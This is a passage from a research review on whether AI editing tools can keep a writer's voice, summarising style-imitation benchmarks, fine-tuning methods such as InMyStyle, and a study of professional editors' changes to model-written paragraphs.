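Gemini managed this largely by copying. Under each of two prompts, about 700 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples, even though one prompt included a strong instruction not to copy. The reviewers themselves repeated only 58 sentences between one set of three reviews and another. Gemini also adapted sentences, such as by changing "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" to "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". A model that did this while editing could insert an opinion the writer once held about something else, or reveal a private detail from an old letter.

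*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) compared several ways of describing a writer to Qwen 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model wrote posts in the style of each of 50 bloggers, working from neutral summaries of their real posts. The table shows how similar different texts were to each blogger's real posts, again measured with LUAR.

| Text compared with the blogger's posts | Similarity |
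|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by a different blogger | 0.626 |
| Model given five sample posts | 0.508 |
| Model given a written profile of the style | 0.502 |
| Model given samples, measurements and other styles to avoid | 0.494 |
| Model given no information about the blogger | 0.484 |

A stranger's posts were more like the blogger's own posts than the model's imitations were. The imitations all remained recognizably the model's, but the samples and profiles did make them differ from one another. In about 92% of comparisons, two posts imitating the same blogger were more alike than two imitating different bloggers.

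Given a profile, the model seems to have exaggerated the blogger's most easily described habits. A second model, acting as judge, listed five distinctive traits for each blogger and found 54% of them in the posts written from profiles, but only 43% in the bloggers' own posts. Sawant points out that the test favored profiles, because a model wrote both the profile and the list of traits. The match in function words, which profiles rarely mention and readers seldom notice, barely improved (from 0.741 to 0.761).

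These experiments probably understate how much of a writer's voice an editor could preserve, since an editor has the writer's own sentences to work from. In a preliminary test, Sawant included the first sentence of the real post in the prompt, with no other information about the blogger. The judge thought 50% of the results could be by the same person, compared with 22% when the prompt contained only a neutral summary. The draft itself may therefore be the most useful sample of a writer's style for editing.

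More writing samples don't necessarily help. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best results with five. The kind of writing also matters. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested how well models could imitate more than 400 ordinary writers. Gupta and Ishihara report that these models did better with news articles and emails than with blogs and forum posts.

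Fine-tuning a model on an author's texts can work better than putting samples in a prompt. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o produced expert-level writing after researchers fine-tuned it on books by living authors. Fine-tuning took 583 times as many tokens on average as prompting with samples. Most people haven't written a book, and *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) notes that a new writer has no past texts to train a model on.

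*Small Is Enough* (2026) presents InMyStyle, a system that fine-tunes a model on one user's documents and then uses it to rewrite AI-edited paragraphs in that user's style. The system trains only a small set of additional weights, and it avoids one of the main privacy risks because it doesn't send the documents to an outside company. The rewritten text moved measurably toward the user's style, but the study involved only one user, and ratings differed considerably between the models used to evaluate the results.

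A personalized model can imitate a writer's voice well without restoring the writer's words. Suppose an editor has changed "go gallivanting" to "go out", and a personalized model is then given only the edited sentence. If the model has been adapted to the writer's taste for old-fashioned words, it may produce "go gadding about", which sounds like the writer but isn't what they wrote. If the original draft still exists, copying the phrase back is easier and more accurate.

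### Learning from professional editors

Developers could also train models on good edits. Changing the training objective can make a model's own wording more varied, but it doesn't supply examples of skillful editing. In 2024, Chakrabarty and colleagues collected such examples by hiring 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs, mostly literary fiction, generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 changes.

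Each change belonged to one of seven categories. The most common were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and cliché (17%). The proportions were similar for all three models. The prompts already included instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language, so this is further evidence that general style instructions have limited effect.

The researchers then used some of the edits as examples in prompts. A model marked the problems in a paragraph and then rewrote the marked passages. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each paragraph without knowing where they came from. On average, the version edited by a writer ranked 1.5, the version edited by a model 2.0 and the unedited one 2.5. Marking the passages by hand didn't change the models' average rank, so their weakness was in rewriting problem passages rather than finding them.

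This improved the quality of the writing, but it isn't evidence about preserving a voice, because no person had written the original paragraphs. The edits also reflect the taste of the professionals who made them. A writing instructor might cut "She will forever be a part of our lives" as a cliché, but a participant in Baumler and colleagues' study added that sentence to make a text sound more like their own writing. A model trained on the professionals' edits might normalize such a writer toward literary fiction.

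Professional editors also differ. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 changes per paragraph and the other two made about six. A model trained on their combined edits could learn a compromise that none of them would have chosen.

Expert edits are expensive as well. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $100 for each batch of 25 paragraphs, and a batch took about three hours. They proposed using each edited paragraph and its original as a preference pair for training, and noted that Meta had used edited replies this way for Llama 3.1. Later researchers have also tried to learn from individual edits, as Liang's team did for grammar, or from an author's own books.

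The most useful data for protecting a writer's voice would be the changes writers accepted or rejected in their own drafts. Software that tracks suggestions could easily collect these, but the company would have to store people's unedited letters and essays. It would also have to distinguish the changes writers wanted from those they accepted without reading.
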